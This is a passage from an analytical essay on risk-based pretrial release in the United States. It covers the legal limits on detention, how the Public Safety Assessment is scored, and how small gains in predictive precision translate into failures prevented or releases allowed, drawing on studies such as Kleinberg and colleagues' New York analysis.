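# Risk-Based Pretrial Release and the Policy Value of Small Gains in Predictive Accuracy

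## How courts decide who is released before trial

Pretrial release is the practice of letting a person who faces criminal charges stay out of jail until the case ends. In the United States, a judge usually makes this decision soon after arrest. The judge has to weigh the defendant's liberty against the risk of a pretrial failure, which means that the defendant misses a required court date (a failure to appear) or is arrested again while the case is pending. Judges have long predicted these failures from experience and instinct. Many courts now also use a risk score, which a formula calculates from the defendant's age and record, and some build their release policy around it. Risk-based release is appealing because a court that could predict failures more accurately could jail fewer people, see fewer failures, or get some of both. The value of a small gain in accuracy depends on how the forecast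 affects who is jailed, starting with what a judge can order.

### From arrest to first appearance

Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for stealing a car. He has a pending theft case and one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a hearing last year. After booking, he goes before a judge for a first appearance, where the court decides whether he waits for trial at home or in jail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe a consensus that, because the charge is unproven, courts should avoid jail at this stage unless the risks of release are high enough.

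Judges often decide on pretrial release with little information. In Dane County, Wisconsin, where Imai and colleagues ran a field experiment with risk scores, the judge has a police officer's sworn account of the incident. A defense lawyer sometimes adds how long the defendant has lived in the area and whether he has a job and family there, and the prosecutor sometimes adds detail on the arrest or criminal record. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes four Utah counties where judges have less information and decide without a live hearing. The judge reads the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history the judge chooses to look up, and rules on release while checking that there was probable cause for the arrest.

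The mildest order is release on recognizance, in which the defendant promises to return to court and pays nothing. Wisconsin courts have him sign a "signature bond" to that effect. A judge who wants more assurance can release him under supervision, with conditions such as regular check-ins or electronic monitoring.

Under cash bail, the court sets an amount, and the defendant stays in jail unless he can deposit it or, where state law allows, pay a bail bond company to post it. Sawyer, Nam-Sonenstein and Wagner (2026), in *Mass Incarceration*, put the median bail at $10,000 and note that people who cannot pay tend to have yearly incomes not far above that. A bail order can therefore amount to detention for a poor defendant.

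Finally, the judge can order detention without bail, called remand. Utah judges rarely did so, but often enough that Imai and colleagues had to treat it as a separate option.

A defendant whom the judge releases on recognizance may still stay in jail because the new arrest broke the terms of an earlier release, because immigration authorities want custody of him, or because he needs detoxification or a psychiatric evaluation.

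The choice among these orders depends heavily on local habit. In Dane County, about 75% of cases in which the judge saw no risk score ended in a signature bond. In the Utah counties, judges without a score ordered recognizance in about 18% of cases. The two groups of defendants may differ, so the gap does not measure the judges' severity alone, but with a gap this wide, courts that use the same forecast will start from very different release practices.

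### What the law lets the judge weigh

According to *Pretrial Assessment Tools*, a summary from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, a project that helps courts adopt risk scores, a missed court date and a new arrest are the only outcomes a court may lawfully consider when deciding whether to detain someone. A job or family in town matters as evidence of how likely those outcomes are. Jurisdictions differ on whether both count. Federal law, the Arizona constitution and the Iowa code direct judges to consider both the risk of flight and the risk of new crime. New York's statute, as Imai and colleagues described it in 2022, allows judges to consider only the risk of flight. Under such a rule, a judge cannot lawfully use a forecast of new arrests, however accurate.

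Two Supreme Court decisions set the constitutional limits. In *Stack v. Boyle* (1951), a trial court had set bail at $50,000 for each of twelve people charged with conspiracy under the Smith Act, a law against advocating the overthrow of the government. The Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment forbids bail higher than an amount reasonably calculated to bring the accused back to court, and that judges must set the amount for each defendant individually.

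*Stack* concerned the risk of flight. The U.S. Supreme Court considered danger to others after Congress passed the Bail Reform Act of 1984, which requires federal courts to detain people charged with certain serious felonies if no condition of release would reasonably assure the safety of others. An appeals court struck down that provision, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision 6 to 3 in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). The majority regarded such detention as regulation, not punishment, and held that the Eighth Amendment does not restrict pretrial detention to preventing flight.

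The Act's safeguards were central to that result. The government must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence at an adversary hearing, where the defendant may have a lawyer, testify, present witnesses and cross-examine the government's. A risk score is hard to use under this standard because it gives the failure rate of people with similar records, while the court must decide whether any condition would make this particular defendant safe to release. A forecast of "any new arrest" also covers petty offenses that have little to do with the safety of others.

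### What the Public Safety Assessment measures

A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to fail if released. Its developers fit a statistical model to past cases and keep the factors that correlate with failure. They can observe outcomes only for defendants whom courts released. This problem, known as selective labels, complicates every later test of the score's accuracy. The score also does not estimate how much supervision or cash bail would lower the risk.

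The most prominent American example is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development, which drew on about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to the University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. The formula uses age, criminal history and whether the current charge is violent, but not race or sex.

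Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists nine inputs and three outcomes: failure to appear, new criminal arrest, and new arrest for a violent offense. A missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or similar order. A new criminal arrest includes a citation or summons as well as being taken to jail. Each input adds points toward one or more outcomes. The totals for the first two outcomes convert to scales from 1 to 6, on which higher means riskier, and the third total converts to a violence flag that is either present or absent. With the point values in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the 21-year-old scores as follows. A dash means that the input plays no part in that outcome.

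| Input | His answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court date, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
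| Missed court date, older | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | No flag |

(For failure to appear and for violence, a prior conviction of either kind earns a single point, and a defendant with both kinds still gets only one.)

Changing a single fact can change the result. If police had arrested him for an assault instead of the car theft, his violence points would rise from 2 to 4 and the flag would appear, but the other two scores would stay the same because neither uses the current charge. If he were 23 with the same record, his new-arrest total would fall from 7 to 5 and his score from 5 to 4. Converting points to scores also discards some of the information in the record before a judge reads the score. For example, new-arrest points run from 0 to 13, but every total of 9 or more becomes a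 6.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits courts from calculating PSA scores by hand, to avoid errors. It also prohibits them from merging the three scores into one.

The scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own table, called a Release Conditions Matrix or Decision Making Framework, that matches combinations of scores to recommended conditions. A 4, a 5 and no flag might lead to recognizance with a reminder in one county and to close supervision or cash bail in another. Each jurisdiction therefore decides how much risk is too much, a value judgment that the formula leaves open. In Dane County, the judge receives a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting history, and may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override.

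### How to tell a good forecast from a poor one

Suppose a score sorts 100 defendants into three risk groups, and someone knows how each defendant would behave if the court released them all. The numbers below are invented, but the overall share who miss a court date is close to the 29% observed in Dane County.

| Risk group | Defendants | Would fail | Would not fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 10 | 10 |
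| Middle | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Low | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The base rate is the share who would fail if the court released everyone, here 30%. If the court flags the high group for detention, 10 of the 20 people it flags would have failed, so its precision is 50%. It catches 10 of the 30 people who would fail, so its recall is 33%. The other 10 people it flags are false positives, whom the court would jail even though they would not have failed.

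Both measures change when the court moves its release line, the level of predicted risk above which it detains defendants, even though the forecast stays the same. If the court also flags the middle group, recall doubles to 67%, precision drops to 40%, and false positives rise from 10 to 30.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score ranks people by risk, regardless of where a court draws the line for release. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who would fail ranks above a randomly chosen person who would not, with ties counted as half. The table has 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. The score ranks 1,000 of them correctly and 400 the wrong way round, and the other 700 are ties because both people are in the same group. The AUC is therefore (1,000 + 350) / 2,100, or about 0.64. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Because the AUC doesn't depend on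 where the line is drawn, a court cannot use it alone to work out what percentage of its decisions will be correct or how many people it will jail needlessly.

A real court cannot fill in the whole table. Once it detains the high-risk group, it observes 20 failures among the 80 people it released, a rate of 25%, but it never learns which 10 of the detained people would have come back without trouble.

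### How many people the decision affects

Older research papers often refer to more than 10 million arrests a year in the United States. That was true until 2019, when the total was 10.1 million, according to FBI figures in Drug Policy Facts' *US Arrests As Estimated By FBI UCR Program*. The total has since dropped by a quarter. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025) estimates 7.5 million arrests in 2024, half the number in the peak year of 1997. About 7 million of the 2024 arrests were of adults. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) lists 413,991 arrests for violent crime and 868,330 for property crime in 2025, but gives no total for all offenses. Arrests overstate the number of release decisions, since police send some people home with a citation and some people are arrested several times in a year.

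Local jails held 658,700 people at midyear 2024 and recorded 7.9 million admissions over the preceding twelve months, with an average stay of 31 days, according to *Jail Inmates in 2024*, a federal statistical report (Zeng 2026). Of those held at midyear, 450,700 (68%) had not been convicted on the current matter, up from 59% in 2014. Jails held some of these unconvicted people for reasons other than a pending charge. Sawyer and colleagues, using somewhat older data, estimated that 426,000 people were held pretrial in local jails, or 465,000 including federal, tribal and youth facilities.

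It is harder to say how many of these defendants get a risk score. In a 2019 survey cited by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, close to two-thirds of jurisdictions used some pretrial assessment tool, but that share gives a rural county the same weight as a large city, so the share of defendants assessed could differ. Mapping Pretrial Injustice, an advocacy project that tracks the tools, found that 11 entire states and 178 counties elsewhere used one of the common national tools, and that more than 50 counties had their own. Imai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that dozens of jurisdictions provide the PSA to judges.

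## How a small gain in accuracy becomes many people

A more accurate forecast helps a court only when it changes whom the court detains. Suppose a court detains a fixed share of its defendants, chooses them by predicted risk, and keeps them in jail until their cases end. Each detained person who would have failed counts as one failure prevented, so the total is:

failures prevented = cases × detention rate × precision

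The first two terms give the number of people in jail, and precision gives the share of them who would have failed. If a better forecast raises precision while the court detains as many people as before, only the last term moves:

change in failures prevented = cases × detention rate × change in precision

The benefit therefore depends on how many people the court detains as well as on the forecast. An extra point of precision gives a court that detains 5% of its defendants one-fifth of the benefit it gives a court that detains 25%.

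### One percentage point in 100,000 cases

In a hypothetical group of 100,000 defendants with a base rate of 20%, 20,000 would fail if the court released everyone. Suppose the court detains 25,000 of them. If precision is 30%, detention prevents 7,500 failures, and the remaining 12,500 occur among the 75,000 people released. If a better forecast raises precision to 31%, detention prevents 7,750 failures and 12,250 occur. That is 250 fewer failures, a 2% drop, with the same number of people detained.

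The court could instead use the gain to jail fewer people. The detained defendants nearest the release line are the least risky of those in jail. Suppose 25% of them would fail if released. Releasing 1,000 of them adds 250 failures, which brings the total back to the original 12,500. The number detained falls from 25,000 to 24,000.

More people switch between jail and release than either figure suggests. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes re-ranking as a series of swaps, in which the court jails the riskiest person it had released and releases the least risky person it had jailed. If the first has a 40% chance of failing and the second a 20% chance, each swap prevents 0.2 failures on average. Preventing 250 failures then takes 1,250 swaps, which change whether 2,500 people are jailed or released before trial.

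### From one court to the whole country

Across 5 million release decisions a year, the same one-point gain would prevent 12,500 failures or allow 50,000 more releases. Five million is a round number, and a realistic estimate takes some care because it should count release decisions rather than arrests.

Kleinberg and colleagues obtained records of 1,460,462 cases from arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, but only 758,027 of them, or 52%, reached a release decision. In 272,381 cases, police had sent the person home from the station with a ticket to appear in court. Judges disposed of another 295,314 at the first hearing and adjourned 131,731 on terms that normally end in dismissal. (The few thousand others were duplicates.) A risk score could not have improved any of those outcomes, because nobody had to choose between release and jail.

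If the New York share held nationally, the 7.5 million arrests estimated for 2024 would produce about 3.9 million release decisions, and a one-point gain in precision would mean about 9,700 fewer failures or 39,000 more releases. Using the older figure of 10 million arrests, and counting each as a release decision, would give 25,000 fewer failures or 100,000 more releases, more than two and a half times as many. New York's police and courts may drop or ticket more cases than others do, so the national number of release decisions could be higher or lower than 3.9 million.

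The number of people released per year is also larger than the drop in the daily jail population. Kleinberg and colleagues put the average jail stay in New York City at about two months. If the 50,000 people in the larger estimate would each have stayed that long, releasing them would lower the jail population by about 8,300 on any given day, which is less than 2% of the 450,700 unconvicted people whom local jails held at midyear 2024.

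### What the formula assumes

The formula treats detention as preventing every failure. A person in jail can't flee, but some defendants post the cash bail that was meant to hold them, and others leave jail partway through the case. For new arrests, jailing one person may not prevent the crime if a group commits it or if someone else takes up the opportunity. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem replacement.

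It also assumes that judges follow the ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed full compliance in their own simulations and said that only experiments could show the actual effect. Two discount factors allow for these gaps:

change in failures prevented = cases × detention rate × change in precision × c × e

Here c, for compliance, is the share of the forecast's gain that remains after the judge's decisions, and e, for effectiveness, is the share of the predicted failures that the court's order prevents. Both equal 1 in the example above. Because the two factors are multiplied, setting both to one-half would reduce the failures prevented from 250 to about 60. Choosing realistic values requires evidence on how judges respond to scores and on whether bail conditions work.

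In principle, c could exceed 1. If judges overrode the score mainly when they had information that the forecast did not use, their decisions would be better than the ranking alone. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for the possibility that overrides make decisions better and the possibility that they make them worse.

The second factor matters less when the court uses its gain to release more people. If detention prevents only half of the failures it is supposed to prevent, each release also adds only half as many failures, and the two effects cancel. The court in the example could release 1,000 × c more people whatever the value of e, as long as e is the same for the people it swaps and the people it releases.

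### Why measures of accuracy disagree

Percent correct is the most familiar measure of a forecast but the least useful one here. In the New York data, judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. A forecast that nobody would miss court would have been right about 85% of the released defendants while identifying none of the risky ones. The problem gets worse when the outcome is rarer. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

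In the 100,000-case example, releasing everyone is correct 80% of the time. Detaining 25,000 people at 30% precision is correct only 70% of the time, because 17,500 of them would not have failed. Flagging someone raises percent correct only if that person is more likely than not to fail, and few defendants are. Percent correct treats a needless detention and a missed failure as equally bad, a value judgment that a court may not share.

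The table shows how the same one-point improvement looks on several measures.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30% | 31% | 1 point |
| Recall | 37.5% | 38.75% | 1.25 points |
| Failures among people released | 12,500 | 12,250 | 2% fewer |
| Failure rate among people released | 16.7% | 16.3% | 0.3 points lower |
| People needlessly detained | 17,500 | 17,250 | 1.4% fewer |
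| Percent correct | 70% | 70.5% | 0.5 points |
| AUC (approximate) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

A developer could advertise the "2%" and a critic could object that the failure rate fell by only a third of a point, and both would be correct. The relative figure is larger because it divides the change by a smaller number. The useful comparison is between the cost of a new system and the 250 fewer failures per 100,000 cases.

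The AUC row rests on the assumption that the scores of people who would fail and people who would not both follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, each 0.01 of AUC adds roughly one percentage point of precision in this court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. In the example court, that range corresponds to precision between about 31% and just under 40%.

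Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, so the conversion can fail badly, because AUC gives equal weight to improvements anywhere on the risk scale. In the earlier example of 100 defendants in three risk groups, the court detains the 20 people in the high group, 10 of whom would fail. If a new model splits the low group of 50 into two halves, one with 8 people who would fail and the other with 2, the AUC rises from 0.64 to 0.68, but the court detains the same 20 people and the same 20 released defendants fail. A different model might leave the low group alone and swap one person in the high group who would not fail for one in the middle group who would. The AUC then rises only to 0.65, but precision rises from 50% to 55%, and 19 released defendants fail instead of 20.

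*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) relates a flag's precision to its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a tool flags people who would fail as people who would not. The odds that a flagged person would fail equal the odds for everyone multiplied by this ratio. In the example court, the forecast flags 37.5% of those who would fail and 21.9% of those who would not, a ratio of 1.7. The base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.7 gives odds of 0.43, which is a precision of 30%. A precision of 31% requires a ratio of 1.8.

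Pollanen calls the inverse of precision the number needed to detain. The example court jails 3.3 people for each failure it prevents, and 3.2 after the improvement.

This relationship limits any forecast, whether it comes from a formula, a neural network or a judge. With a base rate of 20%, a flag needs a ratio of 4 to be right half the time. Violent arrests before trial are the outcome that worries judges most, but flags for them are least often right because their base rate is typically 3%, which raises the required ratio to 32. Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve ratios between 2 and 6, so at that base rate no more than about 16% of flags are right.

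Pollanen also proves that recalibrating a score cannot change precision when a court detains a fixed share of defendants. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities to match the observed failure rates. This may better inform a judge who reads the probabilities, but it does not change the order of the defendants, so a court that detains the riskiest 25% will detain the same people.

### What better models have gained

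Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known comparison between a modern machine-learning model and an older statistical one on pretrial data. The older model was logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. It can reflect that two factors matter more together than apart only if an analyst adds a term for the combination. The newer model, gradient-boosted trees, can learn such combinations from the data. A decision tree sorts defendants with a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether the person has missed court before, and boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.

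The decision trees were trained on 443,751 cases and tested on another 110,938. They predicted failure to appear with an AUC of 0.707. A simple weighted sum of the same inputs accounted for only about half of the variation in the trees' predictions, which suggests that the trees found combinations of inputs that the sum missed.

The trees produced a benefit about 25% larger than logistic regression did, measured in missed court dates prevented or in people kept out of jail. Under the judges' actual decisions, 11.3 of every 100 defendants missed court. In the simulation, re-ranking defendants by the trees' predictions cut that number by 24.7%, or about 2.8 per 100 cases, with the same number of people in jail. If the 25% advantage applies to this result, logistic regression would have prevented about 2.2. Dividing the difference of just under 0.6 per 100 cases by the detention rate of 26.4%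 gives the trees an advantage of about two points of precision.

A two-point gain would prevent more than 500 failures in every 100,000 cases, at almost no extra cost once the software exists. But logistic regression delivered four-fifths of the benefit. Both figures depend on judges complying fully and on the researchers' estimates of what detained people would have done, based on similar people whom judges had released.

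The two models disagreed most about the riskiest defendants. They agreed on only 30.6% of cases in the riskiest 1%, but on 73% in the riskiest 25%. Within the top 1%, defendants flagged by both models missed court 60.8% of the time, those flagged only by the trees 54.4%, and those flagged only by logistic regression 40%. Combined, these rates imply that about 56% of the trees' top 1% missed court, compared with about 46% of logistic regression's.

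The ten-point gap is larger than the two-point gap but applies to far fewer people. A court that detained only the riskiest 1% of 100,000 defendants would prevent about 100 more failures by using the trees. The low overlap matters a great deal to a court that detains only a few extreme cases, and less to one that detains a quarter of its defendants. It also matters to defendants, because a county's choice between two respectable models can determine whether a particular person appears at the top of the list.

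Other comparisons have been less favorable to complex models. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence from simulations mixed. They suggest this is because risk scores usually have only a handful of simple inputs, while machine learning gains most on rich material with intricate patterns, such as images, audio and text. They found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for crime risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The PSA appears to rest on logistic regression, with the results rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

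Dressel and Farid (2018) made the case for simple models famous with *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They found that a linear formula with two features of a defendant performed nearly as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that draws on 137 features. COMPAS was also no more accurate than people recruited online, with little or no expertise in criminal justice, at predicting which defendants would be arrested again within two years.

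The second finding has not held up as a general rule. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly identical results under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people in the three other datasets they tried. The gap was widest when participants did not learn right away whether each prediction was correct. Judges at a first appearance also lack immediate feedback, since any missed hearing or new arrest happens later and they may never learn of it.

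The two-feature result has held up better. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) fitted a logistic regression using only age and the number of prior adult crimes to 6,214 cases from the COMPAS data and tested it on another 1,000. The model reached an AUC of 0.72, near the top of the range for established pretrial tools. The comparison is rough because AUC depends on how varied the defendants are, and these predictions covered two years instead of the time before trial. Still, anyone who proposes a complicated model should have to show how much it adds to those two features.

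Rounding a model's weights also sacrifices little accuracy and may even improve it. *Psychological AI* describes a method for predicting failure to appear, called select-regress-and-round, which keeps a few features, fits a regression, and rounds the weights. The reasoning is that when the future is uncertain, precise weights partly reflect chance patterns in past data, so a cruder formula can predict better.

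Even a crude score can help if current decisions are inconsistent. In *Smart decarceration*, DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque calculated the PSA's six-point new-arrest score for 28,188 people admitted to a large county jail system in the Southeast in 2017 and 2018. In their simulation, releasing people in order of score would have reduced pretrial detention by 7% and new arrests by 13%. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they had to estimate what detained people would have done if released. A county without a score may therefore gain more from adopting a simple one than a county with a simple score would gain from a better model.

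### How much accuracy is left to gain

In principle, forecasts could be much more accurate. A perfect forecast in the example court would put all 20,000 people who would fail among the 25,000 detained, for a precision of 80%. Nobody expects a real forecast to come close, because a missed court date can result from a lost phone or a sick child, and criminal records don't contain that information.

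The broadest recent evidence on predicting life outcomes comes from outside the courts. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used a survey that followed American children from birth. From thousands of variables collected up to age 9, they tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, including school suspensions, drug selling, health and household income. For each outcome they trained up to 15,160 models and tested the best one on families left out of the training data.

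R² measures accuracy as the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The winning models had a median R² of 0.03. Their median gain over a regression on the single most useful feature was 0.01, and for 31% of outcomes the regression did better. For height, the winning models had a large lead over a regression on the child's sex, but it nearly disappeared when the regression also included one hand-picked variable, height at age 9.

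A gain of 0.01 in R² could matter more to a court than the one-point gain in the example. Assume that 20% of defendants would fail, and that predicted risks are accurate on average and follow a bell curve. If the court detains the riskiest quarter, a forecast with an R² of 0.02 gives a precision of about 27%, and one with an R² of 0.03 gives about 29%. When the outcome is hard to predict, a small improvement in a weak forecast still changes the decision for a fair number of people. The harder problem is that such gains are unreliable. A court that switched to a complex model on this evidence would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of getting a worse forecast.

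The number of cases probably explains much of the difference between these results and the New York ones. Cantrell and colleagues worked with 2,121 families, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues built their model from more than 400,000 cases. Flexible models need many examples to tell a real combination of factors from a coincidence. Cantrell and colleagues expect larger samples to help, with diminishing returns, and think newer methods might do better. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* reports that machine-learning models trained on records of convicted offenders in the UK outperformed existing tools at forecasting general and violent reoffending. A small county court may not see the same gain with defendants awaiting trial, who have not been convicted.

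Low scores do not prove that people are inherently unpredictable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines an earlier contest that used the same survey, in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes and none did well. It concludes that the contest supports a narrower claim, that forecasts from typically available data are very likely to be poor, and that richer data might improve them.

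More powerful kinds of model have not yet made predictions from court records much more accurate. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on 2,533 criminal cases from one city, including the clerks' written notes. The model predicted what the court would do at the next hearing, such as set bond or accept a plea. It scored 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect and informed guessing scored 0.18. An older, simpler kind of network scored 0.59, too small a difference to show that either was better. Neither model predicted whether a defendant would fail, so the result bears only indirectly on risk scores.

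Language models have been no better at finding extra predictive information in a standard criminal record. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model's general knowledge helped explain which defendants in one trial reoffended. The model's predictions added nothing to the variables the researchers already had. The test was hard because those variables, including prior history, were themselves poor predictors in that dataset. A language model given the same nine facts as the PSA cannot recover information those facts leave out.

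New information is the more promising route. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) studied a low-security correctional facility where the usual background variables were few and weak. Measurements that a language model derived from residents' written exchanges predicted reoffending well. Cantrell and colleagues cite a similar finding from research on births, where a small survey gave better predictions than a huge government registry, mainly because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children.

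Courts have little of this kind of material at a first appearance. The arresting officer's paragraph is one source that existing scores leave out, and a defendant's own account of work shifts, transport and child care might be another. Researchers would have to test whether each source improves predictions for released defendants. Using either also raises the question of whether a person should stay in jail because of how an officer wrote a paragraph or how the defendant answered a question about transport.

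A poorly built model can also lose more than a better method gains. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment, in settings where past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. Without guidance, even the newest models accounted for this effect correctly in only 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the rate rose to 99–100%. A pretrial score would have the same flaw if it were trained on all past defendants, with those in jail recorded as people who never missed court. The model would then treat the records that led judges to detain people as signs of low risk.

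## Testing forecasts against judges' decisions

Calculations of the value of small gains in accuracy compare one forecast with another. A county that has never used a risk score needs to compare a forecast with its judges' current decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues made that comparison for New York City, and they spent most of their effort on a problem that affects every study of this kind.

### Why a high AUC cannot show that a forecast beats a judge

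Court records show whether released defendants returned to court, but not whether detained defendants would have. This selective labels problem is worse than ordinary missing data because the judges' decisions, which are being tested, determine which outcomes are missing.

Suppose 200 defendants have each missed two earlier court dates. Half of them have a relative in the courtroom who promises to bring them back. The judge releases those 100, and 10 miss court. The judge jails the other 100, of whom 50 would have missed court if released. The court's records do not include the relatives' promises, and they show outcomes only for released defendants. A model trained on those records would therefore predict a 10% failure rate for anyone with two missed dates. A court that relied on the model and released all 200 would expect 20 failures and get 60.

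The model's AUC would not reveal this. Researchers can calculate AUC only from people whose behavior the court observed, and the 100 people in jail are not among them. They also cannot use AUC to compare the judge with the model, because the judge made the same decision about every released defendant, which leaves no ranking to compare with the model's. The New York forecast's AUC of 0.707 means that it sorted released defendants fairly well, but the judges could still have been better at deciding whom to release.

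Outcomes are missing only for defendants whom judges jailed, which helps in testing a forecast. If the forecast would jail someone the judge released, the record shows whether that person missed court. The outcome is unknown only when the forecast would release someone the judge jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues learned as much as they could from the known outcomes before estimating the unknown ones.

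### The New York records

For each of the 758,027 release decisions from 2008 to 2013, the researchers had the defendant's age, most serious current charge and criminal record, including earlier missed court dates. Age was the only demographic information they gave the model. The judges also knew all the charges, saw the defendant's manner and clothes, and had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, which included whether the defendant had a phone and expected anyone to come to court in support. The study therefore compares the model's forecasts with the decisions of judges who already had a simple tool.

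The researchers set aside 203,338 cases for a final check, including every case from some judges and the last six months of the data. They used the rest to train and test the model, which could learn only from the outcomes of released defendants.

To choose the model's complexity, the researchers divided the training cases into five parts, fitted versions of varying complexity to four of them, and kept the version that best predicted the fifth. An overly complicated model picks up chance patterns in the first four parts and then predicts the fifth badly.

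The study reports reductions in "crime", but in the New York results that word means failure to appear unless the researchers say otherwise. They chose this outcome because New York judges could lawfully consider only the risk of flight. Saying that the algorithm would cut crime by a quarter therefore misreports the finding. New arrests were more common than missed court dates. Before their cases ended, 25.8% of released defendants were arrested again, and 3.7% were arrested for a violent crime.

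### Whom the judges released

The researchers first looked at the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, about 1,100 people in the test cases. These defendants had an average predicted chance of missing court of 62.6%, yet judges released 48.5% of them.

Of the defendants in this group whom judges released, 56.3% missed court, nearly four times the rate for all released defendants. Most should have come back if the judges had been picking out the safe members of the group. Police rearrested 62.7% of the released defendants in this group, and arrested 4.8% for murder, rape or robbery, compared with 1.9% of everyone released. The share who missed court was a little below the prediction, so the judges may have had some success at picking out the safer defendants, but not much.

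These figures don't show whether the judges misjudged the risk or were willing to accept it, because the records contain their decisions but not their risk estimates. A judge who thinks jail is justified only when failure is close to certain might knowingly release high-risk defendants.

### Whom stricter judges add to jail

Differences in strictness between judges make it possible to test whether tolerance for risk explains their decisions. Suppose two judges see similar defendants and rank them by risk in the same order, but the stricter judge sets a lower risk cutoff for release. The stricter judge should then jail everyone the lenient judge would jail, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge would release. If the stricter judge's extra detainees instead come from all over the risk scale, tolerance for risk cannot be the explanation.

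The test works only if lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. In New York, the judge a defendant faced depended largely on who was working in the courtroom that day. The researchers compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. They used the 577 groupings that had at least five judges, which held 56.5% of the sample. Within each grouping, they sorted the judges into fifths by leniency. Lenient and strict judges had defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

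Stricter judges detained many lower-risk defendants while releasing riskier ones. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their additional detentions by jailing everyone in the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only 33.2% of their additional detainees came from that group. The researchers found a similar pattern at every level of strictness.

Lenient judges also make it possible to measure how many missed court dates result from the misranking. In an invented example, a lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 850 people, of whom 130 miss court. A strict judge hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 750, of whom 105 miss court. The strict judge's 100 extra detentions prevent 25 failures. Jailing the 100 people with the highest predicted risk among the lenient judge's 850 would also leave 750 released. If 45 of those 100 missed court, 85 failures would remain, compared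 with the strict judge's 105. Every outcome in this calculation was observed, so the researchers don't have to guess what anyone would have done.

Stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction while raising the jailing rate by only 6.3 points. Raising the rate by 13.0 points in this way would have cut missed court dates by 32.9%.

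I consider this the study's strongest evidence, but it has limits.

 

The simulated court keeps the lenient judges' own detentions and adds others chosen by the forecast, so part of its success could reflect unusual skill among the lenient judges. Kleinberg and colleagues tested that explanation and rejected it. The simulation also covers only the effect of jailing more people than the most lenient judges do. A county that hopes to release people whom its judges now jail needs evidence about how those people would behave if released.

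### Re-ranking every defendant

To study that side, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a court that bases every release decision on predicted risk. They divided the data into three sets. They used the first to train the forecast, the second to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, and the third to supply defendants for the simulated court. The second step, called imputation, used the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The researchers kept the second set separate from the training data because testing the forecast against estimates based on its own training cases would have given it an unfair advantage.

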